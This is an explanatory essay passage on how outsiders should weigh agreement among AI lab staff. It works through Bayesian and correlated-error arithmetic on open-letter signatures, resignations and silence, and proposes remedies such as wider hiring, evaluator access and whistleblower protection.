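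If staff would agree with a claim with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true, their agreement shouldn't change an outsider's view of it. A society of astrologers, for example, would agree that astrology works whether or not it did. But if staff would agree with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.3 when it is false, an outsider who starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely should update on their agreement. Out of 100 such claims, half of them true, staff would agree with 45 true ones and 15 false ones, so their agreement should raise her estimate to 75%. They would reject 5 true ones and 35 false ones, so their disagreement should lower it to 12.5%.

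An outsider doesn't know whether staff at a lab agree because of self-selection, persuasion or silence. The table gives each explanation equal probability and is based on the assumption that only persuaded staff respond to whether the claim is true.

| Why staff agree | Chance they agree if the claim is true | Chance they agree if it is false | Chance the claim is true, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
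| Self-selection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Persuasion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Silence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Unknown, each equally likely | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |

The bottom row is below 58%, the simple average of the three rows above. Agreement is slightly more common in labs where it means nothing, so hearing it should make her a little more suspicious. The probability she gives to this being a persuasion lab falls from a third to a quarter.

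The invented numbers favor the gag and marketing readings because they assume the outsider already knew any good reasons that staff such as Ruth had before they joined. But they also count against those readings because they assume a lab's staff are all of one kind, while real labs contain a mixture of people.

An outsider learns more from finding out why staff agree than from hearing them agree again. If better evidence convinced her there was an 80% chance that staff agreed because they were persuaded, the same agreement would raise her confidence in their view from 50% to about 68%.

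### Why 1,134 signatures aren't 1,134 opinions

A large number of signers seems as if it should overcome these doubts. It would if they had all reached their views separately, because their individual mistakes would mostly cancel out. But signers who read the same websites, worked for the same managers and passed the same interviews are likely to make the same mistakes. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The number of independent opinions that would be as accurate as *n* correlated ones is:

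Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from how averaging reduces error. If each person's estimate has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent estimates has variance *v*/*n*. If the errors have correlation *r*, the shared part doesn't cancel, and the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent people whose average estimate would have the same variance.

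The July letter had 1,134 signers on its first day. If *r*, the correlation between their errors, is 0.1, they count as 1,134 / (1 + 1,133 × 0.1), or about 10 independent people. Ten times as many signers would still count as about 10, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*. One well-informed person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add more than thousands of further signatures from the same labs. If individual estimates were typically off by 20 points, the average of 1,134 independent estimates would be off by about 0.6 points, but the average of the correlated ones would be off by about 6.

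The result depends heavily on *r*, the correlation between the signers' mistakes, which nobody has measured. If *r* is 0.01, the signers count as about 92 independent people, and if it is 0.5, they count as two. People who agree because each has checked the facts are not correlated in this sense, so *r* may be low in a group that was persuaded and high in one that copied its opinions.

The formula still works when different pairs of signers have different correlations, as long as *r* is their average. But it assumes that everyone is equally reliable and is estimating the same quantity, and signatures on a carefully worded request aren't really estimates of anything. A shared bias that always pushes the same way can also do more damage than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out the roughly 96% of staff at the three main labs who didn't sign on the first day.

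The size of an audience is an even worse guide than the number of signers. Lichtenberg compared Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views, with a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and got 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million. Lichtenberg argued that Coxon's post spread further because the public had turned against data centres by then. He also cited Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more likely to be right than Leike.

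### Four questions about a new statement

A reader who comes across a new letter or resignation can ask:

1. Who could have signed, and what exactly would they have been agreeing to?
2. What did the signers say before they joined? If they said the same thing, the statement repeats an old opinion. If they said something different, the reader can ask what changed it.
3. Does the view cost them anything? By Altman's account OpenAI had helped to word the July letter, so signing it cost his staff little.
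4. Do rivals' staff share it? If they do, one employer's pressure or publicity can't be the whole explanation, though a common recruiting pool still might be. Agreement from people who never wanted to work at a lab is better still.

Before Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, he expected AGI to take until 2050, according to Sherry. By 2024, after leaving, he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. Selection therefore doesn't explain that forecast, although some of the change probably came from public progress, which had also moved forecasts across the field. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when that could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal makes it very likely that he is sincere, but he is only one person. Whether AGI arrives by 2027 will be a better test of his forecast than his willingness to lose the shares.

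The risk staff take by speaking up matters most when outsiders are judging a lab's conduct. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab cut short its safety tests. If it did, there is a 10% chance that someone on the testing team will say so publicly. If it didn't, there is a 2% chance that someone will make the accusation anyway. An accusation should raise the outsider's estimate to 83%, but silence should lower it only to 48%, because the team would probably have kept quiet in either case. A lab that points to the absence of complaints is therefore offering almost no evidence of good conduct, even if it did nothing wrong.

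### Remedies

Labs could make their staff's agreement more informative by making staff less likely to agree with false claims. How they could do this depends on why staff agree.

If staff agree because of self-selection, the remedy is wider hiring. Suppose 90% of a lab's 1,000 staff accept a claim, and the lab hires another 1,000 people from a field where half do. Agreement falls to 70%. If it rises again over the next year and few people leave, something inside the lab is changing minds, and outsiders would have a reason to ask what. A lab could start by recruiting capable people from outside its current staff's networks.

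If staff have seen persuasive evidence, the remedy is to publish it, or to show it to outsiders when it is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and in September 2026 Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. The dismissals put that promise in doubt. KJZZ reported that Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers, wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He feared that the company would use the affair to end its work with METR. OpenAI said that it was still committed to outside evaluators. To answer Karpf's objection, the evaluators would have to include people from outside the AI safety community, preferably ones who expect to find nothing alarming.

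If staff are afraid, the remedy is to protect people who speak. Google did this only in part after the DeepMind protest. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the lifetime clause against people who leave, and a few days later Google said it had removed the post-employment restriction for new hires. It didn't change existing contracts, so current employees had a promise but not the legal certainty they wanted. British law already voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but that may not help someone who, like Liguori, objects to a lawful military contract. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable at all but told reporters that it would still intimidate people. Google could remove that fear by deleting the clause from the old contracts too.
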